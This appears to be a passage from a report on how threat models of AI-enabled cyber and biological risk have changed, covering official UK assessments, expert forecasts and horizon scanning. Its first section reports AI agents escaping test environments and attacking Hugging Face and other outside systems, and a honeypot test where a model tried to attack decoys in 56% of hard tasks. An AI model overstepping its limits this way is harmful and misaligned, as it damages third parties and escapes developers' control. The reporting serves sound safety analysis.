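- People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a later proposal for capability thresholds shared across the industry.

The threat models in the next version are therefore unknown. The two routes to harm in *Path to Astra* are the best available guide, but they cover only cyber security. It's unclear whether OpenAI will give long-range autonomy its own threshold, or apply the same approach to agents that work in biology.

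There is also some doubt about who is responsible for this work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company disputes this.

### Misconfigured tests or foreseeable warnings

One interpretation is that these incidents were accidents in badly prepared tests. Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured. OpenAI's agents had reduced safeguards and were taking a test of offensive skills, so an attack was much more likely than in ordinary use. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. On this view, developers should fix their tests without changing their threat models.

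A misconfigured test can explain how an agent could reach an outside system, but not why it attacked one. OpenAI examined this with "honeypots", decoy targets that tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. It used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to access the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

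The 56% applies only to very hard tasks in which OpenAI had told the model to develop exploits, so it doesn't show how often the model would misbehave for an ordinary customer. But at that rate, the behaviour is unlikely to have been a freak event. Astra's result suggests that better training can reduce the behaviour, at least in this kind of test.

Critics argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and called the attack a "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment. His argument is compatible with the first interpretation, since careless testing can be an ordinary failure and still be foreseeable.

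OpenAI had considered the general danger. According to the critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version prominently included risks from misalignment during internal deployment, and cyber security was the only category that triggered safeguards against such misalignment. OpenAI had therefore linked misalignment to the right kind of ability more than a year before the attack.

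It's harder to show that anyone should have predicted this particular attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS that it felt "very weird and unprecedented". Earlier incidents that now look like obvious warnings count against OpenAI only if its staff knew about them at the time. The October 2025 and April 2026 cases became public only in September, and a company may find old cases only once it starts looking for them.

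The view that these incidents were a foreseeable warning is stronger overall. Tests will sometimes be misconfigured, and at least two developers have had agents exploit the error. A threat model should treat faulty tests as a normal condition and cover what the agent would do next.

### What self-reported cases can support

The cases show that an AI-driven break-in can happen without a malicious user. The Hugging Face attack had a victim outside OpenAI, and METR and Redwood Research investigated it. Anthropic's disclosure and AISI's report also make it unlikely that the problem is limited to OpenAI.

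The reported cases don't show how common the behaviour is. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK pointed out that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. The total number of runs is also missing, so the rate can't be calculated. Eighty cases in 10,000 runs would be 0.8%, while 80 in ten million would be 0.0008%. When OpenAI disclosed six further cases in September, it cautioned that they didn't necessarily reflect how often such behaviour occurs, according to LBCI's *بعد تصرفات غير متوقعة لنماذجها... أوبن إيه آي تتعهد بكشف انحرافات*.

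Readers also cannot rank companies by the number of incidents they report, because a company that searches its records carefully will find more. As with reports of real attacks, a rise in reported incidents after July could reflect only more searching. According to Boone, Bonta cited OpenAI research from autumn 2026 that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

The evidence about severity is also limited. Breaking into a company or a government website is serious, but no incident reported so far comes close to what OpenAI's 2025 framework calls "severe harm". The risk of a catastrophe is still only inferred from these incidents, but it is reasonable to plan for because the same behaviour in a more capable agent could do much more damage.

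Better evidence may come from evaluators working inside the companies. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, ITPro reports. If these evaluators publish how many runs they examined as well as the incidents they found, threat modellers will be able to estimate how often such incidents occur for the first time.

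## How government and international assessments changed, 2023 to 2026

Governments and international panels try to combine evidence that no single company has. A developer sees how people use its own models, and a security firm sees break-ins at its customers. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (November 2026), the latest British assessment of how AI affects hacking, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Outsiders can't check the classified part. Tech Monitor reported that the British minister Pat McFadden described the previous version as a declassified intelligence assessment when he presented it in May 2025.

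The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, relies on published research instead. A panel nominated by about 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations comments on drafts. The experts who write it control its content, but they still need wording that covers differing views.

International assessments take time to prepare. The first full International AI Safety Report was finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored much higher on tests than earlier models, so Bengio had to add a note about the results before the report was published in January.

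### The NCSC's three assessments

NCSC analysts use a fixed scale of probability words, which makes their judgements unusually easy to compare. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" is 40% to just under 50%, "likely" is 55–75%, "highly likely" is 80–90%, and "almost certain" is 95% or more.

The NCSC published the first assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, in January 2024 and the second, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. It published the third alongside its annual review on 3 November 2026, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK. The last column below gives that review's judgements as the NCSC, its chief executive and techUK presented them.

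| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | "Almost certainly" more attacks, with greater impact | "Almost certainly" more frequent and intense intrusions | "Highly likely" to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency |
| New kinds of attack | The threat comes from better versions of existing methods | "Highly likely" to improve existing methods rather than create new ones | No observed use of AI had enabled a new class of attack |
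| Finding and exploiting flaws | "Realistic possibility" of better tools for the most capable states | "Highly likely" to improve skilled attackers' use of unknown flaws | Attackers can exploit long-tolerated flaws on a scale "once unimaginable" |
| Critical infrastructure | No separate judgement | "Realistic possibility" that critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 | "Highly likely" target of ransomware using AI-powered malware by 2028 |
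| Attacks on AI systems | Outside the assessment's scope | AI "almost certainly" gives attackers more to target | Staff who use unapproved AI tools create a route for attackers |

The clearest change is in the row on flaws. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help mainly with phishing and research on targets, while finding flaws and writing exploits would still depend on human expertise. By May 2025 it thought AI-assisted work on flaws would "highly likely" be the most significant development. This changed the threat model itself, because it moved AI's main contribution to a different step of the attack.

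The row on AI systems differs from the others because it reflects a wider scope. The NCSC explicitly left threats to AI tools out of its 2024 assessment, so their inclusion in 2025 doesn't show that they were new.

The two judgements in the infrastructure row are about different things, so the figures of just under 50% and at least 80% don't show a rise in the same risk. The 2025 judgement was about critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers, and only if defences lagged or stayed the same. The 2026 judgement was about an attack, apparently by criminals. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* describes the attackers as financially motivated hackers who might target power stations, airports and hospitals.

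The 2026 forecast could also come true fairly easily. Google had already reported malware that used AI while running, and in 2025 an extortionist using Claude Code had attacked healthcare providers and emergency services. A ransomware attack on British infrastructure could therefore fulfil the forecast without any further advance in AI.

### Which 2024 judgements aged badly

The 2024 assessment included a table forecasting how much AI would help three groups of attackers over two years. For lateral movement inside a network, the NCSC expected "minimal uplift" for states and organised criminals and "no uplift" for less skilled attackers.

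If Anthropic's account is right, the NCSC's estimate did not hold for GTG-1002, which had Claude use stolen login details to reach further systems in September 2025. The estimate may still have been about right for the typical attacker, since few of the malicious accounts Anthropic later studied had used Claude this way. But a threat model also has to cover the unusual attacker who does the most damage.

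The 2024 text is also hard to reconcile with its own table on how much AI would help less-skilled attackers with malware and exploits. The NCSC wrote that it was "highly likely" that any limited help would go only to attackers who were already capable. Yet the table gave less-skilled attackers "moderate uplift (from low base)" in this area, more than it gave organised criminals.

The NCSC did better at identifying what could make its assessment outdated. It assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" and said this assumption needed to be kept under review, because a breakthrough could change how attackers develop malware and exploits. This was in effect a trigger for revision, but the NCSC gave no measurement to show when it had been met. The 2025 assessment warned instead that "technical surprise is likely", which was more candid about the uncertainty but gave readers nothing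 specific to watch for.

The NCSC also warned early that defenders would have less time to patch. In January 2024 it noted that attackers were already exploiting flaws sooner after a patch came out, and judged that AI was highly likely to make this worse. By May 2025 the time before exploitation had shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would reduce it further. Google's 2026 case of a campaign that began four days after disclosure fits that forecast.

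### Fully automated attacks

The most important judgement in the May 2025 assessment was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027". The next sentence was firmer: "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop."

These two sentences support different plans. On the NCSC's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 25–35%, which is far too high for the operator of a power station to ignore. The second sentence has no probability word, so a reader could easily take it to mean that a skilled person would always be involved.

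The assessment was a good description of what attackers would do next. The NCSC expected skilled people to automate parts of an attack, such as finding and exploiting flaws, which it called "human-machine teaming". Four months later, Anthropic detected GTG-1002 doing almost exactly that.

It's less clear whether the NCSC still holds its judgement about full automation. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) covers the November 2026 review at length but gives no probability for fully automated attacks. The other public accounts emphasise that states will use AI routinely. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, quotes the NCSC's view that China, Russia and others are "highly likely" to do so by 2028. Attackers can use AI routinely while keeping people in charge, so this forecast doesn't show whether the NCSC has changed its earlier judgement.

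Evidence against the NCSC's judgement had grown by then. In the same month, Google disclosed exploit_agent, which could go from a patch to an attack without human involvement. That doesn't refute the judgement, which covered only "advanced" attacks, because attackers were mostly using agents on simple flaws. Two OpenAI models also solved AISI's hardened cyber range unaided, but the range was a simulation with no security team.

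The NCSC's date is also ambiguous, because "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks between February and May 2027. If that happens, the NCSC will have been right if it meant the start of the year, but if it meant the end, an event it considered 25–35% likely will have occurred. Checking such a forecast requires an exact date and a definition of "advanced".

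### What the incident figures support

The November 2026 review's main message was that AI had exposed old weaknesses rather than created new ones. Constantin reports that known flaws, stolen credentials and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) still accounted for most successful attacks. In large organisations, 88% of incidents started in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

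This evidence is useful for deciding which defences to fix first. It is weaker evidence about AI's contribution, because investigators can often see which flaw an attacker used but not whether a person or a model found it. Total harm can also grow without a new class of attack, because known methods can do more damage when attackers can use them against hundreds of organisations at once.

The NCSC's figures don't show a clear rise in attacks either. In the year to August 2026, it received 1,831 reports, provided support in 337 incidents and rated 80 of them nationally significant. A year earlier, it had handled 429 incidents and rated 204 nationally significant, so the two incident counts fell by 21% and 61%. In May 2025, the NCSC had been almost certain that intrusions would become more frequent and intense.

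Possible explanations are that the NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, that its totals leave out unreported attacks, and that its forecast runs to 2027. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Still, the NCSC based its case for a rising threat more on what AI could do than on the number of serious incidents the agency had handled.

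### How probability words get lost

Careful wording helps only if it reaches decision-makers. The NCSC judged an AI-powered ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 "highly likely", or 80–90%. techUK's summary called it "likely", which means 55–75% on the NCSC's scale. The Straits Times' headline, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, made it sound nearly certain, although the article gave the original wording.

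The NCSC itself gave no probability when it described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" in the headline of its announcement, *Cyber chief*. Someone revising a company's threat model from headlines could therefore think the NCSC had become much more certain than it had.

RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* contains an earlier, more modest statement of the 2028 outlook. Horne told the defence think tank that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The two statements forecast different events, so the change from "likely" to "highly likely" doesn't show that the NCSC raised its estimate.

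### Advice in December 2026

Four weeks after the annual review, AISI published the results from its hardened range. The NCSC responded with a post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Haigh wrote that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

Organisations should therefore reopen their risk assessments, since those based on last year's attackers no longer apply. Haigh advised them to fix flaws within hours rather than days, remove internet access from systems that don't need it, and make sure they can isolate and recover compromised systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that organisations should also take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them effectively.

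Haigh acknowledged that this advice was not new. The government had taken the same position in April, after AISI found Claude Mythos Preview much more capable at offensive cyber work than any other model it had tested. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, ministers told companies to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones.

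The consistency is reasonable, because an unpatched server is vulnerable whoever attacks it. But some decisions change when deadlines become this short. A company that patches once a month can't start patching within hours just by working harder. It may need to automate updates, keep staff on call at night, or switch off equipment it had planned to keep for years.

Other governments had already adopted a shorter time horizon. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) describes a rare joint statement on 22 June by the intelligence agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The agencies warned that advanced models were likely to increase cyber risk "over the coming months", whereas the NCSC's assessments usually look about two years ahead.

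The NCSC took 18 months to replace its May 2025 assessment. In that time, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would grow almost fivefold at the rate AISI estimated in November 2025, and about 14-fold at the rate it estimated later. A testing institute can publish a result within weeks, so agencies may do better to issue short updates between full assessments, as the NCSC did in December.

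### Four stages of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, covers a wider range of risks than the NCSC's assessments. An interim edition came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in late 2025, and a second full edition in February 2026.

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
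| Biology | "No strong evidence" that current systems pose this risk | A model sometimes beat experts with internet access at planning; real attempts still need much more | Companies could not rule out meaningful help to novices |
| Cyber | "No substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks and tip the balance towards attackers | Models can do tasks of low and medium complexity | Criminals and state-linked groups actively use AI; who gains more is uncertain |
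| Agents | Researchers are trying to build more capable ones | Companies are investing heavily in them | Their autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before harm occurs |
| Loss of control | Current AI lacks the necessary abilities | "Broad consensus" that current AI lacks them | Current AI lacks them, but is improving in relevant areas |

The wording on biology changed the most, from no strong evidence of a risk to a risk that could not be ruled out. The same weak data can support either wording. The May 2024 assessment put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed there was a danger, while the February 2026 assessment described companies that had put it on anyone who claimed there was none.

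Some of the evidence had also changed. The January 2025 edition described new experiments on planning biological weapons, after which one company raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". But the trial of novices in a real laboratory was not published until February 2026, and its result was ambiguous. The change in wording therefore came more from computer tests and companies' precautions than from proof that novices could do more in practice.

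The updates of late 2025 were issued because one edition a year could no longer keep up with the pace of change. The October update covered capabilities and reported that several developers had strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse as a precaution. Anthropic had done so in May, about five months before this update and nine months before the next full edition. The October update also covered models that seem to recognise when someone is testing them. The November update covered safeguards and risk management.

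The February 2026 edition's assessment of cyber went out of date within weeks. The edition said that fully autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of steps. In April, Mythos Preview completed AISI's long simulated attack on a corporate network, though only in a minority of attempts and against weak defences.

The judgement on loss of control has held up better, partly because the term covers only AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. OpenAI's agents acted outside the company's control when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the company later contained them, so the attack doesn't meet the definition. A threat model limited to permanent loss of control would leave out every such case that a developer managed to end.

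### Renamed institutes

Governments also changed which risks their testing bodies would study. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It kept chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among the risks the institute would study, but said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

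In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". The new body kept its predecessor's work on cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its new tasks were to assess foreign AI systems, including for possible hidden backdoors, and to oppose foreign regulation of American technology that the administration considered burdensome.

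| | United Kingdom, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks |
| Added | Criminal misuse | Foreign AI systems, resistance to foreign rules |
| Dropped or played down | Bias, freedom of speech | "Safety" as the organising idea |
| Stated reason | National security and public protection | Innovation and national security |

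Neither government cited a finding that the risks it dropped had become smaller. These were changes of remit, so threat modellers shouldn't treat them as evidence about bias or any other harm.

Supporters argue that a small institute should concentrate on severe dangers it can test. The British institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute's later work lends some support to the supporters' argument, since its cyber ranges have produced some of the best public evidence on what agents can do.

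Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit. His objection holds even if bias is less severe than a biological attack, because an institute that stops looking for a type of harm will also stop finding evidence that could return it to the remit.

The British institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. Despite its focus on security, in July 2025 it launched a £15 million international fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. This research covers systems that act against their developers' intentions, even when no hostile person is involved. A year later, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations during tests, which gave the institute more reason to support this work.

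### AI agents enter official threat models

The NCSC's assessments of January 2024 and May 2025 cover states, criminals, hackers for hire and political activists, but not an AI system acting without instruction. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, raised that possibility in October 2025, nine months before it happened in the Hugging Face attack. He spoke publicly about future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control, but added that he wasn't forecasting a Hollywood film.

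After the incidents of summer 2026, the NCSC issued a statement by its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, about models "carrying out unsanctioned actions". He called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. OpenAI's delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents supports his warning.

In October 2026 the government committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit to monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents, and a further £120 million to AISI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The creation of a dedicated unit suggests that officials now regard uncontrolled agents as a lasting threat rather than the result of a few badly configured tests.

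Governments have been slower to place duties on developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release systems they couldn't adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even the proposed incident reporting might apply only to the victims of incidents, such as operators of essential services.

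### MI5 on biological weapons

In October 2026, MI5 issued a general warning that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, EconoTimes reported. Developers had started to act on the danger well before then. Anthropic, for example, had switched on its stronger biological safeguards 17 months earlier.

But MI5 could add evidence that developers and academics can't, because it investigates who might want to use a model to cause harm, while trials and benchmarks measure what people can do with one. Even a cautious statement from MI5 that more people were trying to cause harm this way would be new evidence, unlike a warning that AI *could* change the threat, which includes no number of attempts or probability that anyone could check later.

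### Where official judgements led and where they trailed

The dates show no constant delay.

| Judgement | Official date | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will shorten the time between patch and attack | January 2024 | Fast campaigns that Google reported in 2026 | Led by about two years |
| AI will barely help attackers move inside networks | January 2024 | GTG-1002, September 2025 | Wrong for at least one group |
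| Skilled people will automate parts of attacks | May 2025 | GTG-1002, September 2025 | Led by four months |
| Autonomous AI may evade human control | October 2025 | Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Led by nine months |
| Developers need precautions against biological misuse by novices | October 2025 | Anthropic's safeguards, May 2025 | Trailed by five months |
| AI can't reliably carry out long attacks | February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Overtaken in two months |
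| Frontier AI has changed the risk for every organisation | December 2026 | AISI's hardened range, December 2026 | Matched |

This is a selection of prominent judgements, so it can't be used to estimate an average delay. The attribution is also uncertain in places. For example, attackers were already getting faster before AI contributed much, so the NCSC was partly extending an existing trend.

Official bodies were most accurate when they forecast a direction, such as less time to patch or more automation. They were less accurate about what AI couldn't yet do, and some of those claims proved wrong within months. This is roughly what one would expect when a slow process tracks a fast technology, since one better model can refute a claim that AI can't yet do something, while a forecast that something will increase can hold through several new models. Anyone who builds a threat model on an official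 assessment should review its claims about what AI can't do much sooner than its claims about trends.

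## Expert forecasts and horizon scanning

An official claim about what AI can't yet do may stay true for only a few months, so someone has to look for signs that it will soon be out of date. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that could change a risk assessment. Forecasting, by contrast, puts a probability on a defined outcome by a given date, while scenarios describe several plausible futures without estimating how likely each is.

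A horizon scan might find a company that runs laboratory experiments for remote customers. A forecaster might then estimate a 20% probability that, by the end of 2028, at least ten such companies will accept experiments designed entirely by AI agents. A scenario writer would describe a 2030 in which such companies are widespread and ask whether today's safeguards would still work.

### How a horizon scan works

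1. **Choose the assumptions to watch.** Analysts should start with the ones that would change a decision if they failed, such as the assumption that a lone actor lacks practical laboratory skill.
2. **Collect weak signals.** A weak signal is an early, incomplete sign of change that may turn out to mean nothing. It could come from a research paper, a product launch, a fall in prices or an incident report.
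3. **Filter them.** Five articles about one paper are a single signal. Analysts can also discard unsupported marketing claims and anything that wouldn't affect the assumption.
4. **Judge the effect on the threat model.** Analysts identify which part would change (the actor, resources, route, defences, uplift or severity) and in which direction.
5. **Record what would confirm or refute the concern.** The record needs a date, or nobody will know when to check it.

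In a published scan of AI and biology, NTI identified four trends. One was automation, including cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers and reduce the need for years of hands-on training. NTI expected that fully automated research might be possible within a decade. An analyst could turn this trend into a record like the illustrative one below.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
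| Assumption | A lone actor lacks practical laboratory skill |
| Signal | Cloud laboratories do the practical work for customers |
| Parts affected | Resources, and defences if no employee sees the work |
| Would confirm the concern | Novices using a cloud laboratory complete harmless tasks far more often than novices working by hand |
| Would refute it | A trial finds no such difference, or every provider checks customers and orders |
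| Next check | In six months |

Most signals turn out not to matter. If a team collected 200 a year and four mattered, a filter that kept three of those four and a tenth of the rest would pass on about 23 signals, 20 of them false alarms. That is tolerable if each takes an afternoon to check. A stricter filter would pass on fewer false alarms but might miss the only warning of a serious change.

### The 2025 study of biological risk

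The main attempt to quantify AI-enabled biological risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025). The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

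The institute asked how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how 13 possible advances in AI would change that likelihood.

| Condition | Median expert estimate for 2028 | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1 in 333 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1 in 67 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |
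| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |

Safeguards removed about nine tenths of the added risk in the last comparison (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). But the experts had to assume protections against jailbreaks, closed model weights, and a legal duty on DNA suppliers in major economies to screen customers and orders. By late 2026 anyone could download several highly capable open-weight models, and screening rules remained patchy. The 0.4% figure is therefore an estimate of what strong policy could achieve, not of the risk under current conditions.

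The median expert also assigned a slightly lower risk to enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus than to passing a written test, even though the first sounds far more dangerous. Respondents may have treated passing the test as a sign of many other abilities. Whatever the reason, the exact ratios deserve little weight.

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. A threat model based on the panel's forecast would have been outdated before the study was published.

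If the conditional estimate was right, experts should have put the risk near 1.5% once o3 had passed the test. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The earlier estimate came from a different group of people, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that conditional forecasts are better at showing which results would worry experts than at measuring how much the risk rises.

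### Wrong in both directions

Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 respondents to predict the result of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which covers AI more broadly.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When AI matches the top virology team | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
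| Best score on a hard coding benchmark in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Novices with only the internet who complete three core laboratory tasks | 12% | 6.6% |
| Novices with AI who complete them | 27% | 5.2% |

The coding forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

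The apparent error of nearly five years may be too large, because the benchmark's problems change over time and a later set may be harder. A reader of the institute's post also pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two correct answers and 33% is five. Earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to those AI had already solved. The experts were too cautious, but by less than the percentages suggest.

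In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and that both groups underestimated AI progress.

In the laboratory trial, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected AI to help novices much more than it did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group, compared with 16% for superforecasters. There were only 17 virologists, so that difference could be partly chance.

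Based on this record, analysts should expect AI to pass tests sooner than panels predict, but should be slower to assume that novices will benefit in practice. The evidence for this caution about novices is thin, since it comes from one trial with mid-2025 models.

The trial changed some forecasters' estimates. When 65 of the 77 answered again three months later, 26 had lowered their estimated probability of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 had kept it the same and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change may have been reasonable, since the trial measured only one part of the route, but people also update slowly for psychological reasons, which the next section covers.

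Accuracy in predicting the trial's results explained little of the forecasters' disagreement about outbreak risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters had initially put that risk at 0.18%, not far below the full group's 0.3%. The middle half of the full group's estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

### What the UK government expected in 2023

Shortly before its AI Safety Summit, the UK government (2023) published a discussion paper on frontier AI and two papers on future risks. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* used the same kind of probability scale as the NCSC. The government's Technology & Science Insights and Foresight team looked further ahead, to 2030, in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023).

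The first six statements below come from the paper on risks to 2025 and the last two from the paper on 2030.

| Statement in October 2023 | Probability given | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will fully automate hacking by 2025 | "Unlikely" (25–35%) | People still approved the main steps of GTG-1002 in September 2025 | Correctly doubted |
| Open models will overtake the best commercial ones by 2025 | "Highly unlikely" (10–20%) | They stayed behind | Correctly doubted |
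| AI will help less-skilled attackers do what they previously couldn't | "Almost certainly" (95% or more) | One criminal sold ransomware that Anthropic thinks he couldn't have built alone | Supported |
| Physical supply chains will still impede sophisticated physical attacks | "Almost certainly" (95% or more) | No publicly known attack contradicts this | Held, as far as anyone can tell |
| Criminals will be less likely to succeed in using AI to create novel malware by 2025 | None | Google and Anthropic reported AI-assisted malware in 2025 | Understated by the end of 2025 |
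| Political and social risks will become as significant as digital ones by 2025 | None | The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found real-world manipulation with AI documented but not widespread | Probably overstated |
| Demand for high-quality text will exceed supply by 2026 | None, an outside estimate | In 2026, officials thought public text might run out before 2030 | Too early |
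| New frontier developers could include Amazon and Apple | None | Officials' 2026 list has neither, but includes three Chinese companies | Missed the main entrants |

The first four statements can be given a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. At the midpoint of each range, the four scores are 0.09, 0.02 and two below 0.001, with an average of about 0.03. That is very good, but the statements were fairly safe, and the government made its clearest mistakes where it gave no probability.

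The paper on risks to 2025 also set loose deadlines. In one place it referred to "the next 18 months", which ended in April 2025. The malware statement had held up reasonably well by April, but by December it no longer did.

The paper on 2030 correctly predicted that open models would keep improving without overtaking the leading models, but the gap became small. Its June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), estimates the gap at around three months.

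### A scenario that came close

Officials built the 2030 scenarios from five uncertainties, including how capable AI would become and who would control it. Taking two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most varied and informative.

In one of the five scenarios, "Unpredictable advanced AI", highly autonomous agents appear in the late 2020s and sometimes take over data and computing resources to achieve their goals. At the time, the foresight team noted that an early agent called AutoGPT often got stuck in a loop. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to complete a test.

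The UK government had stressed that "Scenarios are not predictions", so it can't claim this as a successful forecast. The scenario also differed from what happened, since its agents come from open-source developers and cause trouble after release, while the real ones belonged to a leading company and were still in testing. But a developer that had compared its test procedures with this scenario might have asked what an agent would do if the procedures failed.

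Less than four weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the Government Office for Science had merged this scenario into another, "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms human experts at almost every cognitive task. The merger made sense because the two overlapped, but it tied the most worrying agent behaviour to much greater ability than the attack required. The office had warned in its main findings that AI could operate outside human control even without dramatic advances.

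The office also revised its slowest scenario, from "AI disappoints" to "Slow Burn", because officials now thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively even if the most advanced capabilities took longer to arrive. Scenarios can't be scored like forecasts, but changes like this one show how what officials consider plausible has shifted.

### Conditional forecasts as signposts

A signpost is an observation chosen in advance because it would change a risk estimate or show which of several futures is becoming more likely. Conditional forecasts can quantify these changes.

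Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. The median estimated probability of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% if about 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did so while the internet-only group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if half succeeded.

Suppose an analyst accepts these figures and, before the new trial, puts the chances of the three results at 80%, 15% and 5%. The analyst's current estimate should then be the weighted average:

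(0.80 × 0.3%) + (0.15 × 0.7%) + (0.05 × 1.3%) = 0.41%

The estimate rises from 0.41% to 0.7% if the success rate in the trial is 25%, and falls to 0.3% if it is 5%. It is a mistake to raise the estimate after a bad result but leave it unchanged after a good one, because the current figure already includes the possibility of a bad result.

The calculation also shows when beliefs are inconsistent. Someone who gives these probabilities but still puts today's risk at 0.3% hasn't accounted for the chance that the trial will go badly.

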